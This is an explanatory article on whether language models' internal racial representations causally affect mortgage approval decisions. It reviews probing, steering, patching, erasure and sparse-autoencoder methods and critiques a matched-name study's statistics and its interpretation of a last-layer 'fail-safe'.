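# The causal role of demographic representations in language model decisions

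## What it means for a model to encode a group and to use it

A language model will often make the same decision on two mortgage applications that differ only in a racially associated name. Even then, its internal states for the two applicants differ through nearly all of its layers.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann found this combination in three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. Whether it matters depends on what the internal difference does. The difference may only reflect the different words in the two applications. It may instead be able to change the decision under other conditions, or it may already influence the decision while something else in the model offsets it.

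### From an application to a decision

Each prompt in the mortgage study casts the model as an expert underwriter, lists six facts about the applicant (name, credit-score bracket, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county) and asks for a one-letter answer, "A" to approve or "B" to deny. The model first cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in Gemma-3-12B-IT, the Google model at the centre of the study. Every layer has an attention block, which brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*,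 describe this running total as the residual stream. For one token, after layer ℓ, it is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where a and f are the attention and feed-forward contributions. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this additive structure with preserving information through the depth of the network. The preservation is not absolute, since a later layer can add a vector that cancels an earlier one. Still, an applicant's name is likely to leave some mark on most later states, whether or not it has any bearing on the loan.

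The state that matters most for the decision is the one at the last token of the prompt. Each token can draw on the tokens before it and never on those after it, so the last token has the whole application within reach, and the model computes its next token from there. A final matrix turns the last state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and a function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. Tripathy and Buckmann set every logit except those of "A" and "B" to minus infinity, which leaves the model a choice of two. The decision then rests on a single number, the decision margin:

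M = logit(A) − logit(B)

The model approves an application when the margin M is positive. In an invented example, "A" scores 18.2 and "B" scores 17.5, so the margin is 0.7, the model approves the application, and the probability of approval is about 67 per cent. A matched applicant with a margin of 0.3 would also be approved. Because applicants can receive the same decision with different margins, the mortgage study compares both decisions and margins. It finds no measurable racial gap in either.

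### Readable, sufficient, necessary

Someone who claims that a model "encodes race" may have any of several things in mind. The weakest is that group membership is *readable*: given only the internal state, an observer can tell which group the applicant belongs to. A stronger claim is that the group signal is *sufficient* to change decisions, so that putting it into a state, or exchanging one group's signal for the other's, changes what the model answers. *Necessity* runs the other way. If the signal is necessary, then taking it out changes decisions that the model makes in the ordinary course of things, and this comes closest to what people usually mean when they accuse a decision-maker of using race. (Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, separates out one more property, whether the internal arrangement of groups mirrors real differences between them.)

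An observer can establish readability by watching the model run. Sufficiency and necessity call for interference, and researchers interfere in three main ways. Steering adds a chosen vector v to the state while the model runs, with a multiplier α that sets how much of it to add:

h̃ = h + αv

In the mortgage study v is the group difference vector μ, which is the average state for prompts with Black-associated names minus the average state for prompts with White-associated names at the same layer, or else the same vector with its sign reversed. Activation patching replaces part of the state with the corresponding part of the state h′ from another prompt, where P selects the part to replace:

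h̃ = h + P(h′ − h)

Erasure removes the component of the state that lies along a direction u, of length one, that distinguishes the groups:

h̃ = h − (u·h)u

Steering gives evidence about whether a representation is sufficient for a behaviour, and erasure gives evidence about whether it is necessary. Patching can do either, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose one prompt produces a behaviour and a second does not. Copying some activations from the first into the second tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying from the second into the first tests whether the model needs the original activations to maintain the behaviour. Either result holds only for the kind of prompt used in the experiment.

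### Why a successful probe shows only readability

The standard test of readability is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states to predict some property of the input. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. Demographic groups are highly readable by this test. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users stated their gender, race and class. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the three largest of the four models, AUC exceeded 0.98 for all three attributes. The probes also worked when users gave only a name. In Magistral 24B, they recovered gender from first names with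 an AUC of 0.989 and race from last names with an AUC of 0.984.

The researcher fits the weights of such a probe separately from the model, and the fitting does not test whether any later layer of the model responds to the direction they pick out. This is a greater concern with matched applications, because the two prompts contain different names, and any network that carries the name forward will have states that a good classifier can separate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of causal inference. A probe establishes an association between state and label, which is not enough to conclude what would happen if the state changed. An earlier layer could hold some other quantity that drives both the state under study and the behaviour.

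*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts an early complaint about probes, that they can score well by memorising which words go with which label. Control tasks address this by giving the same words random labels. If a probe learns those just as easily, its score on the real labels shows little about what the model encodes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe can recover. Working with BERT, an early language model from Google, they erased every direction from which a linear probe could recover a grammatical property and then measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could identify where phrases begin with 85 per cent accuracy, yet erasing that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94 per cent. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech reduced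 it to 12 per cent, but removing the same number of random directions already reduced it to 56 per cent. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property reduced word-prediction accuracy, though six is a small number for judging a correlation.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap within a single probe. The experiment used a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, under prompts that told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a state into a sum of recurring directions called features, supplied the features to be tested. They were ranked in two ways: by how closely they line up with the probe, and by how strongly they affect the margin between "True" and "False". Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. Deleting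 features that ranked high on both flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random features flipped 1 per cent. The probe is still relevant, since deleting the probe-only features had some effect and earlier work had already shown that the probe's direction as a whole affects behaviour. But its weights mix features that affect the answer with features that mostly affect the probe's own reading, and the weights alone don't show which are which.

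*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that a model's internal score for a user's expertise shifts with the user's race and gender, while its behaviour largely does not. This resembles the mortgage result and is equally ambiguous. The model may not use the race signal, or the signal may have an effect that something else cancels. Neither a probe nor a comparison of outputs can show which is true.

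### Why sufficiency and necessity need separate tests

A signal can be capable of changing a decision without the decision depending on it. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two imaginary circuits, which can be adapted to lending. Suppose a model denies a loan whenever either of two components signals some feature of the applicant. Switching the signal on in one component is enough to cause a denial, but switching it off there changes nothing if the other component still carries it. If the model instead denies the loan only when both components carry the signal, adding it to just one does nothing, while removing it from either one prevents the denial.

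Trained networks contain both arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" components that take over part of the work when a researcher disables the main one, which makes the main one look less important than it is. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives the same reason for preferring steering to deletion: when several features carry a representation, deleting one leaves the others intact, but adding to one can still bring out the behaviour. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) examines a network in which patching a single site was enough to produce a behaviour, but disabling the weights that feed the site left 57 per cent of the answers correct.

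A failed intervention can also mislead if it is too narrow. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* concerns models that learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe identified the task with 100 per cent accuracy at individual tokens, but replacing the state at any one of those tokens never transferred the task to another prompt. Replacing the states at all the examples' output tokens together transferred it in up to 96 per cent of cases. A patch that covers one token of a mortgage application could likewise miss a signal spread over several tokens.

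Where researchers intervene in a model matters as much as how widely they intervene. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets, a task whose correct solution is fully known. In the harder versions of the task, probes could recover how deeply each position was nested, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, yet erasing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link. However, interventions inside the attention computation showed that the depth and distance directions do help determine which link the model forms. The erasure result therefore shows that the model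 can do without those directions at one place in the network, but does not show that it never uses them.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), researchers should claim to have found a mechanism only if patching restores the behaviour, deletion destroys it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search.

### States that no prompt would produce

An intervention can also have the expected effect without showing how the model normally makes decisions. Adding or removing a vector may put the model in an off-distribution state, one that no ordinary prompt would produce, and its behavior there may have little to do with how it handles real applications. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common techniques, including edits along the average difference between two classes,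 all produced states that differed from natural ones. This difference can be harmless, for instance when later layers do not respond to it.

A toy network in the same paper shows the harmful case, using an intervention much like steering with a group difference. Three units receive a state of four numbers, each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network answers "class A" if the outputs add up to more than zero. Grant and colleagues take two natural states of class B and add to each the average of class A minus the average of class B. Both answers change to "class A", one through a unit that natural class A inputs also activate, and the other entirely through a unit that stays at zero for every natural input of either class. The answers alone therefore don't show whether the intervention worked through a pathway that the network ordinarily uses.

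The toy example adds the difference once. Tripathy and Buckmann add theirs at multiples of up to forty, so the steered states behind the mortgage result may lie outside the range the model normally produces. *Many Are My Names* accepts that steering is an off-distribution intervention, so it draws conclusions from the direction and consistency of an effect and not from its size at different multipliers. Even when steering reliably flips a decision, this does not identify the direction the model relies on. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that infinitely many vectors, added at one layer, have equivalent effects on behaviour, because one can change a vector in any direction to which the output does not respond.

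Grant and colleagues call off-distribution states "divergent representations", but in the mortgage study "representational divergence" means the distance between the model's internal states for two groups. The states for Black-associated and White-associated names can be far apart even when both are typical for their prompts. Steering can also produce a state unlike any the model normally computes, even where the two groups barely differ.

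## Measuring the gap between equal decisions and different internal states

Tripathy and Buckmann borrow their design from labour economics. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered American job advertisements with fictitious CVs, randomly giving each a name typical of either Black or White Americans, so that any systematic difference in callbacks had to come from the name. Tripathy and Buckmann replace the employer with a language model and the CVs with mortgage applications. They also examine the model's internal states, which has no equivalent in a study of employers.

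### 1,500 matched pairs

The two applications in a pair differ only in the name, which is one of 15 Black-associated names on one application and one of 15 White-associated names on the other. They share one of 20 credit-score brackets, one of 15 brackets for the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value), one of ten US counties, an income between $40,000 and $150,000, and a loan between $200,000 and $1 million. Gemma-3-12B-IT makes 3,000 decisions across 1,500 pairs. The researchers read each decision directly from the logits of "A" and "B", so sampling adds no randomness.

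Equal treatment would mean little if the model ignored the applications altogether. It doesn't: approvals become more common as credit scores rise, and the average decision margin, which is negative for low scores, climbs steadily from a score of about 600. The model is strict, though, perhaps because random draws can combine an income of $40,000 with a loan of $1 million. It approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black-associated names. In numbers of pairs:

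| | Black-associated name: approved | Black-associated name: denied |
|---|---|---|
| White-associated name: approved | 397 | 12 |
| White-associated name: denied | 10 | 1,081 |

Tripathy and Buckmann compare the two rates with McNemar's test, which uses only the 22 discordant pairs, those in which the two applicants received different decisions. If the name has no systematic effect, each of these pairs is equally likely to favour either group. The observed split was 12 to 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur 83 per cent of the time under this assumption (p = 0.83). The split would have to reach 17 to 5 for the test to reject equal treatment at the usual 5 per cent level.

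Failing to reject equality is not the same as showing it. A confidence interval is more useful here, because it gives the range of gaps that the data still allow:

gap = (12 − 10) / 1,500 ≈ 0.13 percentage points

standard error = √(22 − 2²/1,500) / 1,500 ≈ 0.31 points

95% interval = 0.13 ± 1.96 × 0.31, or about −0.5 to +0.75 points

At the upper end of the interval, having a Black-associated name would reduce approvals by about 11 in every 1,500 applications. That bound is tight for prompts of this kind, but probably a little too tight, because the calculation treats the 1,500 pairs as independent even though they reuse only 30 names. If a few names account for most of the discordant pairs, a new set of names could produce a gap outside the interval.

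Names can also affect individual decisions when the averages are equal. In 22 pairs, changing only the name changed the decision. That is 1.5 per cent of all pairs, but 5.3 per cent of the 419 pairs in which at least one applicant got the loan. The model may be responding to race in opposite directions for different applicants. Alternatively, these applications may be so close to the threshold that almost any change of wording would change the decision. Rounding may also account for a few of the changes, because the study runs the model in BFloat16, a number format that represents values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Counting how many decisions change between two names of the same race would help distinguish these explanations. If about as many change, the 22 pairs show sensitivity to names in general.

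The decision margin can reveal smaller effects than the decision can. Tripathy and Buckmann regress both the decision and the margin on race, credit-score bracket and their interaction, controlling for the other facts in the application. This lets them estimate the racial gap in each credit bracket, and they find no significant gap in either outcome. But their regression has no term for the pair, so much of the variation between applications remains in the error. Subtracting one margin from the other within each pair would remove that variation and could detect a consistent shift that the regression misses. The evidence for equal margins is therefore less precise than the design allows.

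Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed parity on the same 1,500 pairs. In all three models, the result is specific to this prompt. Gaps can appear when a prompt adds realistic context, and in the mortgage study, rewording the underwriter's instructions without mentioning race produced a gap of more than 27 points.

### What a name stands for

The applications in a pair differ in name, and a name can suggest class, age and region as well as race. Some names are also rarer than others in the model's training text, or break into more tokens. Giving both applicants the same income and credit score doesn't remove any of these differences.

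In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different ways of signalling race are interchangeable. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. They asked Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled the user's race in four ways: a first name, a question rewritten in African American Vernacular English, an earlier conversation with a user from the group, or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". For every prompt, they measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one given without any cue, then correlated these shifts across prompts. If the four cues were interchangeable, the correlations should be close to 1.

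Three lists of names with very little overlap produced shifts that correlated at about 0.99. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and explicit statements, about 0.7 between earlier conversations and the other cues, and only 0.49 for dialect. When Tonneau and colleagues kept the cue and switched the group from Black to White, the shifts correlated at about 0.98, compared with 0.66 when they kept the group and changed the type of cue. How a prompt signalled race therefore affected the answers more than which race it signalled.

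The gaps between groups also varied with the cue. Names and earlier conversations usually led to nearly the same average outcome for Black and White users, while dialect and explicit statements often did not. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the gap varied. On identical questions, some cues led to favourable answers more often for Black users than for White users, and others led to them less often.

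For the mortgage study this is partly reassuring, since the near-perfect agreement between name lists suggests that another 15 names per group would give much the same result. But names are also one of the cues to which these models respond most evenly, so parity across names is weak evidence about an applicant who states their race or writes in dialect. The comparison is limited because the cues in Tonneau and colleagues' prompts describe the person asking, whereas the mortgage prompt describes a third party. Tonneau and colleagues also measured only answers, which can't show whether the group difference vector from names points the same way as one built from dialect.

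### Three measures of divergence

Tripathy and Buckmann compute the group difference vector from the states at the last token. If h_B,i and h_W,i are the two states for pair i, then over N pairs the vector at layer ℓ is

μ(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_B,i(ℓ) − h_W,i(ℓ)]

Their first measure of divergence is the raw length of this vector, ‖μ(ℓ)‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The second divides that length by the average length of the two groups' mean states, h̄_B and h̄_W:

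ρ(ℓ) = ‖μ(ℓ)‖ / ½(‖h̄_B(ℓ)‖ + ‖h̄_W(ℓ)‖)

The third is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two states in a pair and ignores their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and the study averages it over pairs:

cos(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ h_B,i(ℓ)·h_W,i(ℓ) / (‖h_B,i(ℓ)‖ ‖h_W,i(ℓ)‖)

These measures can disagree. Multiplying every state at some layer by ten makes the raw length of μ ten times larger but leaves ρ and the cosine unchanged. Because μ averages the differences before their length is measured, shifts that point in different directions for different applicants cancel out. The cosine is computed for each pair before averaging, so it also reflects shifts that cancel in μ.

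The raw length in Gemma-3-12B-IT rises from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the penultimate one, then falls to about 8 in the last. Cosine similarity stays close to 1 throughout, with a small dip at the end, but this is weak evidence that the states are nearly identical. A difference at right angles to the state and 1 per cent as long lowers the cosine only to 0.99995. Even unrelated text can score highly. Ferrando and colleagues note in their review that the states of randomly chosen tokens tend to point in similar directions, with an expected cosine close to 1.

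### Does the model amplify the difference?

Before the first layer, μ is exactly zero because both prompts in a pair end with the same token, which makes the two states at that position identical. Information about the name can reach that position only through attention. Any difference earlier in the prompt, racial or not, would therefore produce a curve that starts at zero and rises. Tripathy and Buckmann describe the rise from 0 to 1,200 as the model amplifying a demographic signal, but the beginning of the curve does not need that explanation.

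Further along, the comparison that matters is with the growth of the states themselves. Tripathy and Buckmann report that μ amounts to about 1 per cent of the individual states at layer 24, where the divergence starts to grow, and again at layer 46, where it peaks. (They compare root mean squares, or RMS, which is the length of a vector divided by the square root of its number of entries, so the ratio is the same as for lengths.) The raw growth between the two layers splits into two factors:

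growth of ‖μ‖ = growth of the relative difference × growth of the states

The relative difference is about 1 per cent at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it has barely changed, and nearly all the raw growth comes from the states getting longer. At layer 46, μ has a length of 1,200, which implies a state length of about 120,000. If, for illustration, the state at layer 24 had a length of 10,000 and μ a length of 100, the raw difference would have grown twelvefold by layer 46 without becoming any larger in proportion to the state. Because "about 1 per cent" is rounded, the relative difference could still have risen, for example from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, but this would be far less than the raw growth.

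A transformer's internal states normally grow from layer to layer. Ferrando and colleagues describe evidence from several language models that the length of the residual stream increases exponentially with depth. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama across the five layers it examined. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), this happens largely because a running total of vectors gets longer unless the additions systematically point against the existing total.

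Gemma's states are very large even by these standards. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, had to run Gemma 3 models in a format with a wider range because some internal values exceeded 65,536, roughly the most that the common float16 format can hold. Large values need not have large effects, however. The team set the most extreme ones in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 5.49 to 5.52 on Wikipedia articles. (Other models collapsed under the same treatment, so this is no general rule.)

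Later layers also take little notice of the overall scale of the stream. In the common design that *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) analyses, each layer rescales the stream to a standard size before computing with it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(Norm(h(ℓ−1)))

The layer's computation then depends far more on the direction of the state than on its length. If the two groups' states differ by 1 per cent, the next layer receives a difference of about 1 per cent, whether the raw length of μ is 100 or 1,200.

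Raw lengths have already produced one misleading result for a model closely related to the mortgage model. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) measured how similar the states at different layers are in sixteen models, and summarised this as a single number per model. Fifteen fell below a reference value calculated for layers with unrelated contributions, but the base version of Gemma-3-12B was 17.6 per cent above it. When the researchers rescaled every token's state to the same length, Gemma fell well below the reference like the rest. Their measure pools all the tokens in a passage, and unusually long states at the first token seem to have distorted it. The mortgage study avoids that specific problem by reading only the last token, but differences in length could still distort its results.

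Still, the constant share shows that some of what the later layers add depends on the name. If they had added identical vectors for both groups, the difference in the illustration above would have stayed at 100 while the state grew to 120,000, and its share would have dropped below 0.1 per cent. This dependence need not involve any special treatment of race, because a layer whose input differs slightly between two prompts will usually produce slightly different output. Showing that the model amplifies race in particular would require comparing μ with other differences in the same applications, such as the difference between two counties or two neighbouring credit brackets, and finding that the racial one grows faster.

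Tripathy and Buckmann also find growing divergence in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, which supports the general pattern. But the raw size of the divergence can't be used to tell which model carries more racial information, because the length of internal states varies between models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* found that states in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as those in Llama at corresponding layers.

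### The drop at the last layer

Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the fall from 1,200 to 8 as a "fail-safe". In their account, the model keeps and amplifies the racial difference, learns to ignore it in later layers, and then suppresses it almost to zero just before answering. This interpretation depends on what the software returns as the last state.

The study runs Gemma through Hugging Face's Transformers library. According to the library's documentation page *Model outputs*, some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it. Gemma 3 does this: its code stores the state that enters each layer, then normalises the final layer's output and stores only the result. For 48 layers, this produces a list of 49 states: the embedding, the raw outputs of layers 1 to 47, and the normalised output of layer 48. Tripathy and Buckmann number their states the same way, from 0 for the embedding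 up to the last layer. If they took their states from this list, as they probably did, the last point on their curve is on a different scale from the others.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Gemma's final normalisation divides each entry of the state by the RMS of the whole state and multiplies it by a learned weight g for that entry:

Norm(h)ⱼ = gⱼ · hⱼ / RMS(h)

A state in this model has 3,840 entries, so a length of 120,000 corresponds to an RMS of about 1,900. Dividing by 1,900 reduces a difference of 1,200 to about 0.6. The reported value is larger, at 8, perhaps because the learned weights increase the difference again or because the last layer increases it before the normalisation. In either case, the division is more than enough to explain the fall without any suppression of race.

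The cosine similarity also fits poorly with the idea that the last layer acts as a fail-safe. If that layer removed most of the racial difference, the two groups' states should line up more closely there, but their cosine similarity dips. Dividing each state by its own RMS should not cause the dip, because it leaves the state's direction unchanged. The learned weights might cause it, since they can alter angles, so this evidence is only suggestive.

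A normalisation step treats every prompt alike. It would shrink the raw difference between a good and a bad credit score as well as the difference between two names, and the model clearly still uses credit scores. The divergence in Qwen2.5 also falls at the last layer, but by less, which could mean that its states are on a different scale before normalisation. Capturing the output of layer 48 before normalisation would show whether normalisation causes the drop in Gemma. Until someone does this, the drop is no reason to believe that the model has a fail-safe, and the equal decisions need another explanation.

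### The within-race placebo

Any two names might produce a difference between states, so Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the analysis with pairs of names that were both White-associated or both Black-associated. These placebo vectors were much shorter than μ, both in raw length and relative to the states, and were much less effective for steering.

This rules out the explanation that μ is only what remains after averaging the quirks of individual names. Each name shifts the state in its own way. When both names in a pair come from the same list and their order is arbitrary, each name adds its shift to the average about as often as it subtracts it, so the shifts cancel as the pairs accumulate. When the names come from different lists, the shifts cannot fully cancel, and whatever the 15 Black-associated names have in common that the White-associated names lack remains in μ.

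The placebo does not identify that common property. Averaging would preserve the difference in race, but also any differences in class, rarity or number of tokens if the two lists differ in them. Tripathy and Buckmann argue against an explanation based on tokens by showing that the values in the residual stream have nearly identical distributions for both groups at the middle and late layers. But two quite different states can have the same distribution, because it does not record which entry holds which value. A difference of 1 per cent would also be hard to see in the distribution.

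A stricter placebo could compare two lists of White-associated names that differ in class, or match the Black-associated and White-associated lists for rarity and number of tokens. Another could split the 30 names into random halves, which can be done in more than 77 million ways, and count how often the resulting vector is as long as μ. One could also measure the length of the difference in each pair before averaging, to test whether swapping names across racial lines moves the state further than swapping them within a group. The length of the average vector cannot show this, because the differences can cancel out when averaged.

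### The search for a race feature

Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to find out what μ consists of, using sparse autoencoders, which break a state into features. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the state from the active ones:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets small values to zero, so only a few entries of f are active for any one state. Training brings the rebuilt state ĥ close to the original h. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name. The mortgage study used ready-made autoencoders from Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers all layers of the Gemma 3 models.

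At layers 12, 24, 31 and 41, Tripathy and Buckmann regressed the activity of each autoencoder feature on the applicant's race, controlling for the other facts in the application, and ranked the features by the size of the race coefficient. None of the top features was recognisably related to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the model may spread racial information over many features, or that autoencoders with about 16,000 features are too small to isolate it.

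Size alone is an unlikely explanation. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used autoencoders of the same width and found race features in two older, smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They fed the models hospital discharge summaries from patients who had reported their race as Black or White, and trained a probe to predict race from the features. In both models the most predictive feature responded to references to African Americans, and also to mentions of cocaine, incarceration and gunshot wounds. By itself it predicted patients' race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger, although only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mentioned race. When the researchers increased its activity, both models judged far more patients to be at risk of becoming belligerent.

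Ahsan and Wallace recorded each feature's highest activity anywhere in a long document, so a feature that fired on a single word still counted. The mortgage study's other measurements all come from the last token. If its feature analysis does too, it would miss a feature that fires on the applicant's name but is inactive by the end of the prompt. The inputs also differ, since discharge summaries contain many more clues than a form with six facts.

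The feature labels may also be part of the problem. Ahsan and Wallace found that the published descriptions of features often failed on clinical text. One feature, described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", activated on text about heart-valve replacements. They had another language model write new descriptions from clinical examples. A feature that responds to Black-associated names on loan applications could likewise have a label that doesn't mention race.

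The ranking could also hide such a feature. A feature with high overall activity can have a large race coefficient even when its activity changes only slightly in proportion, and can rank above a weaker but more specific one. An autoencoder also learns to reconstruct the whole state, and may lose a difference of 1 per cent in the part it fails to reconstruct. Passing μ through the autoencoder would test this. If most of the vector disappears, the features never contained the information.

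## Why an internal difference may leave decisions unchanged

The equal decisions in the mortgage study still need an explanation, and there are at least seven candidates. A little algebra makes them easier to compare. For pair i, let δᵢ be the difference between the two applicants' states at some layer, h_B,i − h_W,i. Let rᵢ be the read-out direction, the direction in which a change to the state moves the decision margin, with a length that gives how fast the margin moves. For small differences,

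M_B,i − M_W,i ≈ rᵢ·δᵢ = ‖rᵢ‖ ‖δᵢ‖ cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the two vectors. The difference δᵢ may be too short to matter, may lie at right angles to rᵢ, or may have nothing to do with race. The read-out direction depends on everything the later layers do, so it may be short at a late layer, change with the prompt, or combine several paths whose effects cancel. Even when no single product is zero, positive and negative ones can average out. More than one of these may be true of the same model.

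### A difference off the read-out direction

At the last layer, this account is true by arithmetic. The margin there is

M = (w_A − w_B)·Norm(h)

where w_A and w_B are the rows of the final matrix that produce the logits of "A" and "B". The average gap in margins is therefore (w_A − w_B)·μ, with μ calculated from the normalised states. If average margins are equal, μ must lie at right angles to w_A − w_B, however the model got there. The account only explains something if it also holds earlier, where later layers could still have turned the difference towards the read-out direction.

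A model's internal state can differ in many directions that don't directly affect its decision. Gemma-3-12B-IT's states have 3,840 entries, and a random vector typically has only 1/√3,840, or 1.6 per cent, of its length along any given direction. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes the same geometry in a task with four answer options. The state may contain information about a speaker's emotion, but that information can directly change the options' relative scores at the final position only through its component along the few directions that separate them.

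*Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that, during training, the states of Pythia-6.9B encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before the model's output expressed it. In the smaller Pythia-1B, applying the read-out from the end of training to states from early in training raised accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 80 to 92.5 per cent. But the gain disappeared when the researchers rotated the later read-out to match the early one as closely as possible.

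A direct test of this account is to compute rᵢ, the gradient of the margin with respect to the state, and measure the angle between rᵢ and μ at every layer. If adding μ at its natural size at a given layer moves the margin, the account is wrong for that layer. Results from adding large multiples of μ are weaker evidence. Tripathy and Buckmann multiply μ by up to 40, which turns a component 1.6 per cent as long as the original vector into one 64 per cent as long.

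### A difference too small to cross the threshold

Suppose a Black-associated name lowered every margin by 0.05. An applicant with a margin of 0.7 would drop to 0.65 and still get the loan, and only applicants with margins between 0 and 0.05 would lose it. Average margins should then be lower for Black-associated names, and in nearly all discordant pairs the applicant with the Black-associated name should be the one denied. Neither pattern appears in the mortgage study. Its regression may be too imprecise to detect a shift of 0.05, but such a shift can't be the main source of discordant pairs that split 12 to 10.

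A stronger version of the account is that small differences have no effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions where small changes to a model's internal state barely affect its output, but at the boundaries of these regions the output changes sharply. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied these "activation plateaus" along directions that include gender and wealth. They built the gender direction from sentence pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated states at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards this direction, without changing their length, and measured how far the state near the end of the network moved.

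Small rotations of the model's internal state had almost no effect. The state was rotated by 20 degrees to make the model write recognisably feminine text. A racial difference that is 1 per cent as long as the state, and at right angles to it, amounts to a rotation of about 0.6 degrees.

The plateaus are more robust in some directions than in others. A rotation split evenly between two meaningful directions, such as gender and wealth, had to be about 5 per cent larger to leave the plateau than their separate thresholds would imply. Pairs of random directions showed almost no such increase. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as a sign that networks correct noise while preserving meaningful features, which would make a demographic direction one of the harder ones to suppress. They also consider that the network may instead pull artificial states back towards those it normally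 produces, in which case a difference between two real applications might pass through uncorrected. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also reports that later layers partly correct disturbances to the directions closest to the model's prediction, but the correction is far from complete in some models.

The mortgage data give some evidence against a plateau. If the later layers flattened small differences, μ should shrink relative to the state, but its share is about the same at layers 24 and 46. This isn't conclusive, because attention to the applicant's name could keep renewing the difference. Steering at very low doses would be a better test. On a plateau, the margin should stay constant at first and then change suddenly, whereas a small effect should grow in proportion to the dose from the start.

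### Opposite effects that average out

A name could affect many applicants without producing an average gap. Suppose a Black-associated name lowers the margin by 0.3 for low-income applicants and raises it by 0.3 for an equal number of high-income applicants. The average gap would be zero, and the discordant pairs would split about evenly, as they do in the mortgage study.

Tripathy and Buckmann's regression could detect opposite effects in different credit-score brackets, but not at different incomes. Comparing margins within pairs of applications that differ only in the name could detect both. If the differences in margin vary more between a Black-associated and a White-associated name than between two names from the same group, half the pairs could be used to predict which applicants a Black-associated name helps and which it hurts, and the other half to test the prediction. A pattern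 that holds in both halves would be unequal treatment, even with equal approval rates.

### Cancellation by another path

Two paths through the network can carry the same signal but have opposite effects. In a hypothetical case, an applicant with a White-associated name has a margin of 0.3. A Black-associated name lowers the margin by 0.5 through one path and raises it by 0.5 through another, so the margin stays at 0.3 and the decision is the same.

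| Intervention | Margin, White-associated name | Margin, Black-associated name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Remove the lowering path | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
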